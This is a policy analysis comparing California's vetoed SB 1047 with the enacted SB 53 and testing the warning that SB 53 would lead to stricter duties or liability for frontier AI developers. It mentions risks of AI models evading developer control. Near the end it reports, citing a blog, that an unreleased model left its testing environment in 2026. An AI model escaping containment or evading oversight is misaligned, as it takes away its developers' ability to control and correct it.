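# California's SB 53 and the warning that it would lead to liability for frontier AI developers

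## From SB 1047 to SB 53: the two bills compared

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that regulates the companies building the largest artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, follow the practices they publish, and send certain reports to the state, but lets them choose their own safety measures. Exactly one year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe and imposed penalties if a breach of the law caused harm.

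Opponents of SB 53 warned that it would be a first step back towards SB 1047. This "ratchet claim" holds that passing SB 53 makes duties like those of SB 1047 more likely and harder to reverse. Arguments about it often fail to distinguish three kinds of legal burden. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information truthfully. A conduct duty governs how a company builds, tests, secures or releases a model. Liability for harm exposes a company to damages or penalties if its model hurts someone. SB 1047 contained all three, while SB 53 consists almost entirely of disclosure duties. The one partial exception concerns the promises a developer makes in its own published framework.

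### What SB 1047 would have required

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. LegiScan's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists five amended drafts between 5 June and 22 August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. They also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing thresholds by regulation.

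Most of the duties in SB 1047 depended on its definition of "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The list was open-ended, since it also included other grave harms of comparable severity.

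Six provisions gave the bill its force:

1. Reasonable care against critical harm. Before training began, a developer had to put a written safety and security protocol in place and take reasonable care to keep its models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release it had to test the model, keep records good enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.
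2. Full shutdown capability. Also before training began, the developer had to be able to stop, promptly, the training and operation of the model and of every derivative under its control. Copies that had passed out of its control were exempt.
3. Annual third-party audits. From 1 January 2026 an independent auditor had to check each year whether the developer was complying with the bill's safety requirements. The auditor would see unredacted material, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the report.
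4. Penalties and suits by the Attorney General tied to harm. Where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power behind the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. Damages, punitive damages and injunctions were available too.
5. A state oversight board. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations and guidance of the Government Operations Agency, a state department. These covered the computing thresholds, binding rules for audits, and the prevention of unreasonable risk.
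6. Customer checks by computing-cluster operators. An operator of a large cluster had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's resources. The definition of a cluster started at a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, a rate at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days.

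Duty 4 was narrower than it may sound, because the Attorney General had to show a violation of the bill before a developer could be liable for harm. A developer that met every requirement owed no penalty under that provision, even if its model did damage. In judging reasonable care, a court could weigh the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorous the risk work had been. None of these factors was conclusive. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and it rose with the cost of training. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted this liability onto customers.

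Duty 2 required the developer to be able to shut down its model, but SB 1047 did not create a shutdown authority, meaning a state power to order a developer to halt a model. To have a model halted, the Attorney General had to ask a court for an injunction.

In addition to the six provisions, SB 1047 included disclosure duties. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol, file a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Most of SB 53 comes from this part of the bill.

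### The veto and the working group

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", when smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

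Newsom's veto message shows more support for regulation than the veto itself suggests. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and "severe consequences for bad actors", and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not object to audits, a shutdown capability or harm-based penalties as such, so the message does not amount to a rejection of conduct duties in principle.

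Newsom's first objection also fits badly with the bill he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which focuses the law even more on the largest developers. SB 53 does answer his complaint about stringent standards, since it sets no standards.

On the day of the veto, Governor Newsom announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California,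 Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025.

The legislature took up that report almost immediately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill for a hearing on 16 July 2025. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the working group at length and describes the group's approach as "trust but verify". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, used the same phrase.

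The trust half of the advice starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. The working group cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it, to argue for laws that make internal risk assessments public. It recommended that developers report adverse events to the state and that users be able to report them voluntarily. It also suggested protecting employees who disclose dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. On scope, it thought a computing threshold works best as a first filter, and that lawmakers should be able to change the number or even the measure.

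The group argued that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology this new, so transparency is "not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it". It called third-party risk assessment essential. Outside evaluators are more numerous than any company's staff, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer. During public comment, stakeholders had replied that the auditing field was immature, that evaluation standards were lacking, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models. That exchange largely explains what later happened to the audit clause in SB 53.

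### Who SB 53 covers, and what counts as catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, sets its scope through a few definitions. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must make a few basic disclosures, but only large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

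Almost everything in the statute refers to "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts that must both be present. The first is a threshold of harm: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The second is a route to that harm. The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

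- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk must both meet the harm threshold and arise through one of the three routes, but the second requirement is easy to miss. The Assembly committee's September 2025 synopsis of the bill describes catastrophic risks simply as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the routes appear only on later pages. Suppose doctors rely on a frontier model for dosing, and a single error in it could kill 60 patients. The deaths would exceed the threshold, but none of the three routes applies, so the risk falls outside the statute. A risk that a model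 might give a lone criminal expert help with a poison gas that could injure five people also falls outside, because too few people would be harmed. If a gang uses a model as a tool in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, and people direct each step, their oversight rules out the second route.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk even where both parts are met: risks from information already public in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and risks from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. SB 53 has no open-ended category like the one at the end of SB 1047's list.

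### What a developer has to do

A large frontier developer must first write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics for the framework to cover. Three are the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and the review of both before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. Another four are security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), the use of outside assessors, the response to serious incidents, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The other three are national and international standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

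The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the bill requires no threshold, test or safeguard. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses none.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it also requires a developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework. If a company publishes a commitment to withhold any model above a certain capability threshold until particular safeguards are in place, breaking that commitment violates the law. The company therefore writes the rules for its own conduct, and it can change them. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute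 does not prohibit changes that loosen the framework.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to meet its framework. A system card or model card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the same information. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

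Transparency reports cover only released models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing, a large frontier developer must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the public records law. In its published documents, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

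SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a developer could make an honest and reasonable mistake in a risk assessment without violating the law, but could not claim to have run tests that never took place.

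SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, to Cal OES, and it bars them from retaliating against employees in safety roles who raise certain dangers. The act provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which SB 1047 had also proposed.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, whether or not anyone was harmed. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and a smaller share for a larger company, though penalties for several violations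 would add up. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

### The yearly recommendations

SB 53 contains one mechanism for its own revision. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and advise the Legislature on whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must take account of federal and international thresholds, consult industry, academics and open-source developers, and prefer definitions that a company can apply to itself in advance and outsiders can check.

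This clause is the most obvious candidate for a ratchet built into SB 53, but it is modest. The department's recommendations are not binding, and they concern which companies and models the law covers. A proposal to add audits or a shutdown requirement would fall outside the department's mandate under the clause. The clause does guarantee that frontier AI comes back before the Legislature every year. In the opening findings, the legislators also wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

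### How the drafts changed

When SB 53 came before the Assembly privacy committee in July 2025, it left the penalty amounts blank and had no audit requirement or revenue threshold. Wiener then agreed to committee amendments, most of which strengthened the bill. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, a change the final law kept, and restored two elements of SB 1047 in weaker form.

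One was a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge compliance, then sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General. This audit was lighter than the one in duty 3 of SB 1047, which would have checked compliance with the statute's own requirements, including the duty of care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called independent audits essential to the bill's purpose and compared going without them to letting students grade their own exams. The 2030 start date was its response to the complaint that there were too few qualified auditors.

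The other element would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled, but would not have required them to have that ability.

The July amendments also set penalties that increased with the danger a violation created. An unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and developers had 30 days to correct a first one. A knowing violation that did create such a risk carried a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $10 million if repeated. These penalties still differed from liability for harm, because they depended on risk and required no injury, but they were closer to it than anything in the final act.

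By September most of this was gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, reported that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". It no longer required audits. The revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The Attorney General could no longer adjust the bill's coverage by regulation, and the Department of Technology would instead make yearly recommendations. Assessments of risk from internal use, which developers would have had to publish, became confidential summaries. The earlier draft had also counted assistance with a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, but the final text requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. One change broadened the bill, as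 frontier developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments had left out, now had to produce the short transparency report and incident reports.

By that hearing, the concessions had won over few of the bill's critics. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, remained opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some opponents might not have had time to respond to the new text. Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would cover, supported it.

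Both committee analyses record a Senate vote of 37–0, and the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees had approved the bill 12–0 and 10–0. All three votes came before the September amendments, and the Senate voted before the audit clause was added. The votes show broad support for a frontier AI transparency bill, but not how members regarded the final compromise or whether they would have accepted audits.

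This history bears on the ratchet claim in two ways. Pressure from companies and trade groups weakened the bill between July and September 2025, so a proposal for stricter duties could clearly be reversed while it was still a draft. Later bills would have to overcome the same opposition. But an Assembly committee and the bill's author had wanted audits before SB 53 became law, which makes it harder to credit the law's passage with creating the demand for audits that returned in the 2026 bills.

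The table sets the six provisions of SB 1047 against the law that California enacted.

| SB 1047 duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasonable care against critical harm | Required before training and before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | No duty of care. Large frontier developers must comply with the framework they write for themselves |
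| 2. Full shutdown capability | Required before training begins | None. The July 2025 amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they had the ability |
| 3. Annual third-party audits | From 2026, on compliance with the bill's safety requirements | None. The July 2025 amendments would have required audits from 2030, on compliance with the developer's own protocol. Developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
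| 4. Penalties and suits by the Attorney General tied to harm | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation for failures to publish, report, speak truthfully or follow the framework; harm is not a condition, and the Attorney General gets no action for damages |
| 5. State oversight board | Nine-member board approves regulations and guidance | None. Cal OES receives reports, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to three definitions |
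| 6. Customer checks by computing-cluster operators | Identity checks, records and the ability to shut down a customer's resources | None |

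## The warning: who made it and what it claims

Many companies and trade groups opposed SB 53 in 2025, but few said in public that it would lead back to SB 1047. Most complained about the bill's own burdens or having to follow different rules in different states. Testing the ratchet claim therefore means piecing it together from a handful of statements that do not all make the same prediction.

### Who predicted escalation

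The phrase "slippery slope" comes from the journalist Albergotti (2025). In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, published on the news site Semafor in the week the bill was due for a vote, he wrote that AI companies opposed it "as the first step down an onerous slippery slope". The wording is his own, and he did not attribute the view to any particular company. He then discussed a comparison OpenAI had drawn with the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970. In his account, CEQA looked like a simple requirement that development should not harm the environment, but it tied the state down in long court battles. If SB 53 followed that path, lawsuits would make it more burdensome without the Legislature needing to vote for SB 1047's duties.

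OpenAI's own text is milder. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), warned against inadvertently creating a CEQA "for AI innovation". He warned that California would then fall behind other states and even other countries. He also hoped the state would spare smaller developers "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". SB 53 contained no such regime, so he may have meant SB 1047 or a future bill, but he named neither. He mainly asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

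Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, made the clearest prediction under his own name. In *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control published shortly before the final votes, he forecast two extensions of the law. He read SB 53 as not regulating large companies that license and customise another firm's model, but wrote that if the practice became common, "California will push legislation to regulate those large companies, also". He also told frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold to plan as though their exemption "will narrow or vanish as soon as the political will exists", citing the bill's finding about smaller companies.

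Chilson also expected lawsuits. Large frontier developers must brief their boards on employees' internal safety reports, and he called the resulting records a "discovery goldmine". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side obtains documents from the other. Plaintiffs could use the briefings to argue that directors knew of a danger and did nothing.

Chilson expected the same disclosure duties to reach more companies, and he expected private lawyers to exploit the records. He did not predict that California would bring back SB 1047's rules on how companies develop models, and he thought SB 53 "less onerous and problematic" because it left them out. His reading of the customisation loophole is open to doubt. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the statute counts computing used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning, so SB 53 might already cover some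 of the companies Chilson thought it missed.

### Who objected on other grounds

The most common complaint was about a patchwork of state laws. The day after Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" drawn from some 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. When Newsom signed the bill, Vanessa Day, executive director of the American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, said she shared the aim of transparency but feared "50-state compliance regimes" (American Innovators Network, *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law*, 2025). She repeated the point a month later in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* (Day, 2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet also wanted the federal government to set the policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

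This objection differs from the ratchet claim, though the two are easily confused. Fifty mild state laws with different reporting forms would be a patchwork even if no state had moved towards SB 1047. A single strict federal statute that displaced state law would end the patchwork but still impose on companies the duties feared in the ratchet claim.

Other opponents objected to the burdens the bill would impose. Project Liberty (2025) quoted Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying that the law "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". Anjney Midha, a partner at the same firm, had made an argument closer to a slippery slope about SB 1047, the earlier and stricter bill. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, he said that it would "set a precedent for other states". Albergotti quoted a policy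 analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Taken literally, that complaint supports penalties tied to harm, which the same group had opposed in SB 1047.

The fullest statement of the industry's case is a joint letter from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September 2025. The three groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They thought quarterly summaries of internal risk were too frequent, and they wanted the bill to specify that a developer is not responsible for changes an unrelated company makes to its model. They mentioned precedent only once, when they said that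 special whistleblower rules for one industry would set "a poor precedent", and they did not predict a return to SB 1047.

Three of the bill's opponents also asked for a change that would have extended the law to some smaller developers. They objected to the revenue threshold because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build powerful and risky models, and they wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. If California later drops the threshold, it will roughly meet that request.

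Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, did not warn of escalation. He called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he doubted that mandatory disclosures would settle most Americans' worries about AI, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

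Opponents may have had fears they did not state publicly. Transformer reported that lobbyists were making their case mostly in Wiener's office and seldom in opinion columns, so Albergotti could have heard a worry that nobody published. But the private complaints that Transformer listed were needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. They did not include a return to SB 1047. The evidence that companies held the ratchet view is thin, but the view may still be right, and it deserves a more careful statement than its proponents gave it.

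### The claim as four premises

Set out in full, the ratchet claim needs four premises:

1. SB 53 creates definitions and institutions that make stricter law cheaper to pass and run.
2. The people behind SB 53 want stricter law.
3. Opposition weakens once lawmakers have conceded the principle that the state may regulate frontier models.
4. Lawmakers do not reverse the steps they have taken.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explained how such a sequence could happen. He asked when a modest decision, A, makes it more likely that other people will later adopt a stricter one, B, which the supporters of A may not want. He answered that there are many separate mechanisms, so anyone who warns of a slippery slope should say which one is at work. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that the first step need only make the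 next one more likely, not inevitable or even highly likely.

Volokh serialised his article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in 2022. The post on what he calls cost-lowering slopes, *Slippery Slope June*, opens with gun registration. Registration and confiscation are different policies, but a government with a register knows where the guns are, which makes confiscation cheaper. In SB 53, the closest equivalent to the register is the frontier AI framework. An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. SB 1047 had to supply its own, reasonable care, whereas a bill written after SB 53 could require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether they follow the framework they have already published. It could also use SB 53's definitions and have the results sent to Cal OES, which already receives reports.

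The objection is that these were never the main obstacles. The July 2025 audit clause did not depend on anything SB 53 set up, and it failed because of opposition. Publishing frameworks does not train auditors either. Disclosure may also weaken the case for further law, since the evidence it produces could turn out to be reassuring. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

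The second premise, that SB 53's authors want more, has the best support. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and accepted an audit clause in SB 53 until September 2025. His allies said openly that they were not finished. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that supported the bill, welcomed the new law in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) with the words "While more work remains". MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called SB 53 a small step that "lays a foundation for policymakers to build from".

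In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast conversation with Frazier and Rozenshtein, Wiener said that SB 1047 "was a liability law", that this "didn't fly", and that SB 53 is a transparency law. He had begun SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, and waited for the working group's report before adding more. When he announced the July amendments, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. An opponent could conclude that he gave up liability for lack of support and would restore it if he could, but he could equally have decided that disclosure was the better approach.

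A sponsor cannot pass a bill alone. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told CalMatters that his office had helped shape that bill's final amendments. A sponsor's wish for stricter law shows that somebody will keep proposing it, but not that SB 53 makes it more likely to pass.

**Weaker opposition.** Several of Volokh's mechanisms bear on the third premise, on which the argument mostly depends. One is that people come to accept the idea behind a law because the law exists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and valued the ban on assault weapons because it would "desensitize the public". Under SB 53, a legislator used to seeing companies fined for breaking their own safety promises may see little harm in letting the state write some of those promises.

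A related effect is that people tend to prefer middle options. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh gives the example of a total handgun ban, which looks extreme when no handguns are banned. Once small, cheap handguns are banned, it becomes the middle option between that ban and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, mandatory audits were near the strict end of the options in Sacramento before SB 53, but now look like a compromise between SB 53 and SB 1047. This example is less clear-cut because SB 1047 came first and had already made SB 53 look moderate.

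People also tolerate a series of small changes that they would resist as one large change. If California cut the revenue threshold from $500 million to $100 million, the figure in an earlier draft, the change would affect few companies and might attract little attention. Opposing a small change can also make people look extreme. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, Volokh imagines a neighbour who cares intensely about a ban on .50-calibre rifles and looks a little fanatical to anyone who does not expect broader laws to follow. A company that campaigned against publishing a safety plan when most of its competitors already published theirs would have run the same risk. That might help explain why lobbyists preferred approaching Wiener's office to going to the newspapers.

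The least obvious mechanism is the need for enforcement, which leads some opponents of a law to vote to tighten it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) gives the example of people who would prefer to keep marijuana legal but, if the state bans it, would rather see the ban enforced strictly than widely ignored. SB 53 invites a similar reaction because it lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework but provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) put it. The state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

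A made-up legislature of 100 members shows how this could produce a result that most of them dislike:

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of regulation who also dislike unenforced laws | 40 | No law | Disclosure with audits | Disclosure alone |
| Supporters of disclosure who think audits too costly | 35 | Disclosure alone | No law | Disclosure with audits |
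| Supporters of audits | 25 | Disclosure with audits | Disclosure alone | No law |

Disclosure with audits loses to no law by 75 votes to 25 if it is proposed at the outset. Disclosure alone passes by 60 to 40. But when the supporters of audits then propose adding them, the opponents of regulation also vote for the amendment, and it passes by 65 to 35. The middle group, which supplied most of the votes for disclosure, gets the outcome it wanted least. Volokh calls preferences like the opponents' "multi-peaked" because the opponents like both ends of the scale better than the middle.

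Real opponents of SB 53 may not resemble that first group. A company that resents paperwork has good reason to prefer a law whose disclosures nobody checks to one that requires annual audits, and the trade groups welcomed the September amendments that removed the audits. Wiener relied partly on embarrassment to discipline any company that admitted having no safety policy.

Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* discusses three standard objections to slippery-slope arguments, the second of which is that people who can distinguish A from B today should still be able to do so later. This objection has some force here, since a duty to publish a plan, a duty to take reasonable care and a duty to pay for damage are easy to tell apart. Opposition could also weaken for reasons unrelated to conceding a principle, and an accident may have had that effect on OpenAI. Alex Goryachev (2026) reports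 on a personal blog that the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 after one of its unreleased models left its testing environment.

The fourth premise is that steps down the slope can't be reversed. This is somewhat plausible, because a company that has paid to comply has a reason to keep its competitors under the same rules. In its letter of support, in the same committee analysis, Anthropic argued that without SB 53 developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It also praised the bill for creating "a level playing field".

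But the made-up legislature also shows how much depends on this premise. After the audit amendment passes, a motion to repeal the whole law would pass 75 to 25. The stricter law survives only if nobody puts repeal to a vote, or if members have changed their minds in the meantime. Congress could also reverse the steps through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Albergotti had heard that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to block state AI regulation. If a first step provokes preemption, companies end up with fewer state duties than they started with.

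### The rival prediction

A modest law can also reduce demand for a strict one. Schraub (2013), in *Sticky Slopes*, described cases in which a social movement's victory "acts to block, instead of enable, further policy goals". On this view, legislators can point to SB 53 when constituents want something done about dangerous AI, and companies can tell legislators that California already regulates them and should wait to see how the law works.

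Some features of SB 53 fit this prediction. The September amendments barred cities and counties from passing certain rules of their own on frontier models, so the state's light rules displaced any stricter local ones. The law could also limit regulation outside California. Tran (2025) suggested in *Governing Frontier AI* that it could be a blueprint for a national framework, and a federal law that copied SB 53 and preempted everything else would stop the states from going further. Less than two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted stronger rules, was worried enough to argue against using it as the federal standard.

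Advocates will keep proposing new bills whichever prediction is right. If the ratchet claim is right, stricter proposals should do better after SB 53 than similar ones did before it, and former opponents should begin to drop their opposition. If the rival prediction is right, legislators and governors should cite SB 53 as a reason to reject stricter proposals.

### Five tests

The ratchet claim has no deadline, and the CEQA comparison spans decades, so a first year with little stricter law would be only modest evidence against it. Stricter laws in that year would not prove the claim either, since SB 53 might not have caused them. Five results would still bear on the claim.

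1. **California adds SB 1047's duties.** The claim gains support if the state enacts a duty of care, a required shutdown capability, compulsory audits or penalties tied to harm. A bill that someone merely introduces counts for little, because legislators introduced such bills before SB 53. It would count against the claim if the Legislature rejected these duties, if a governor vetoed them, or if California passed only further disclosure duties. A refusal that cited SB 53 as sufficient would favour the rival prediction.

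2. **Other states copy SB 53 and go beyond it.** The telling case would be a state that borrowed California's definitions and attached a conduct duty or liability for harm. States that copied SB 53 unchanged, or cut a stricter bill down to its level, would count against the claim. New York's RAISE Act needs care as evidence. Its legislature had passed the bill before SB 53 became law, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so SB 53 cannot explain how strict it was at that stage.

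3. **Disclosures become grounds for liability for harm.** Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. This test would succeed if a court held a developer liable for an injury partly because of what it had published or reported under SB 53. It would fail if courts rejected such arguments, or if plaintiffs won on grounds that would have served them equally well without the law. A state penalty for a false statement does not count. Nor does a lawsuit based on a policy that a company had published voluntarily before SB 53 applied.

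4. **The law reaches smaller developers.** This is Chilson's prediction. A lower revenue or computing threshold would support it, as would heavier duties for companies that customise other firms' models. If the thresholds stayed where they were or rose, that would count against it. Even a clear success would show only that disclosure duties had spread to more companies, and it would say less about a ratchet if the pressure came from large companies that wanted their smaller rivals covered.

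5. **Nobody loosens the law.** Repeal, federal preemption, higher thresholds, lower penalties or the 60-day period for corrections that the trade groups wanted would each count against the claim that the steps are hard to reverse. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict, so using that power would not be a loosening. A company that weakened its own framework would not be loosening the law either.

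## Whether published safety commitments create liability for harm

SB 53 provides no remedy for people injured by an AI model. The warning that it would lead to liability for developers could still come true in the courts, because California already has general laws against negligence, deception and unfair business practices, and a developer's published safety commitments may help someone who sues under them.

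### What SB 53 says about lawsuits

The penalty clause allows recovery "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General" but does not say whether an injured person may sue for damages. The law firm Stubbs Alderton & Markiles, in *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026), reads the act as giving private people no right to sue over violations, except for employees who suffer retaliation. That is probably correct, because California courts let private people sue under a statute only if the Legislature intended it, and lawmakers wrote an express right to sue into the whistleblower provisions but not the rest of the act.

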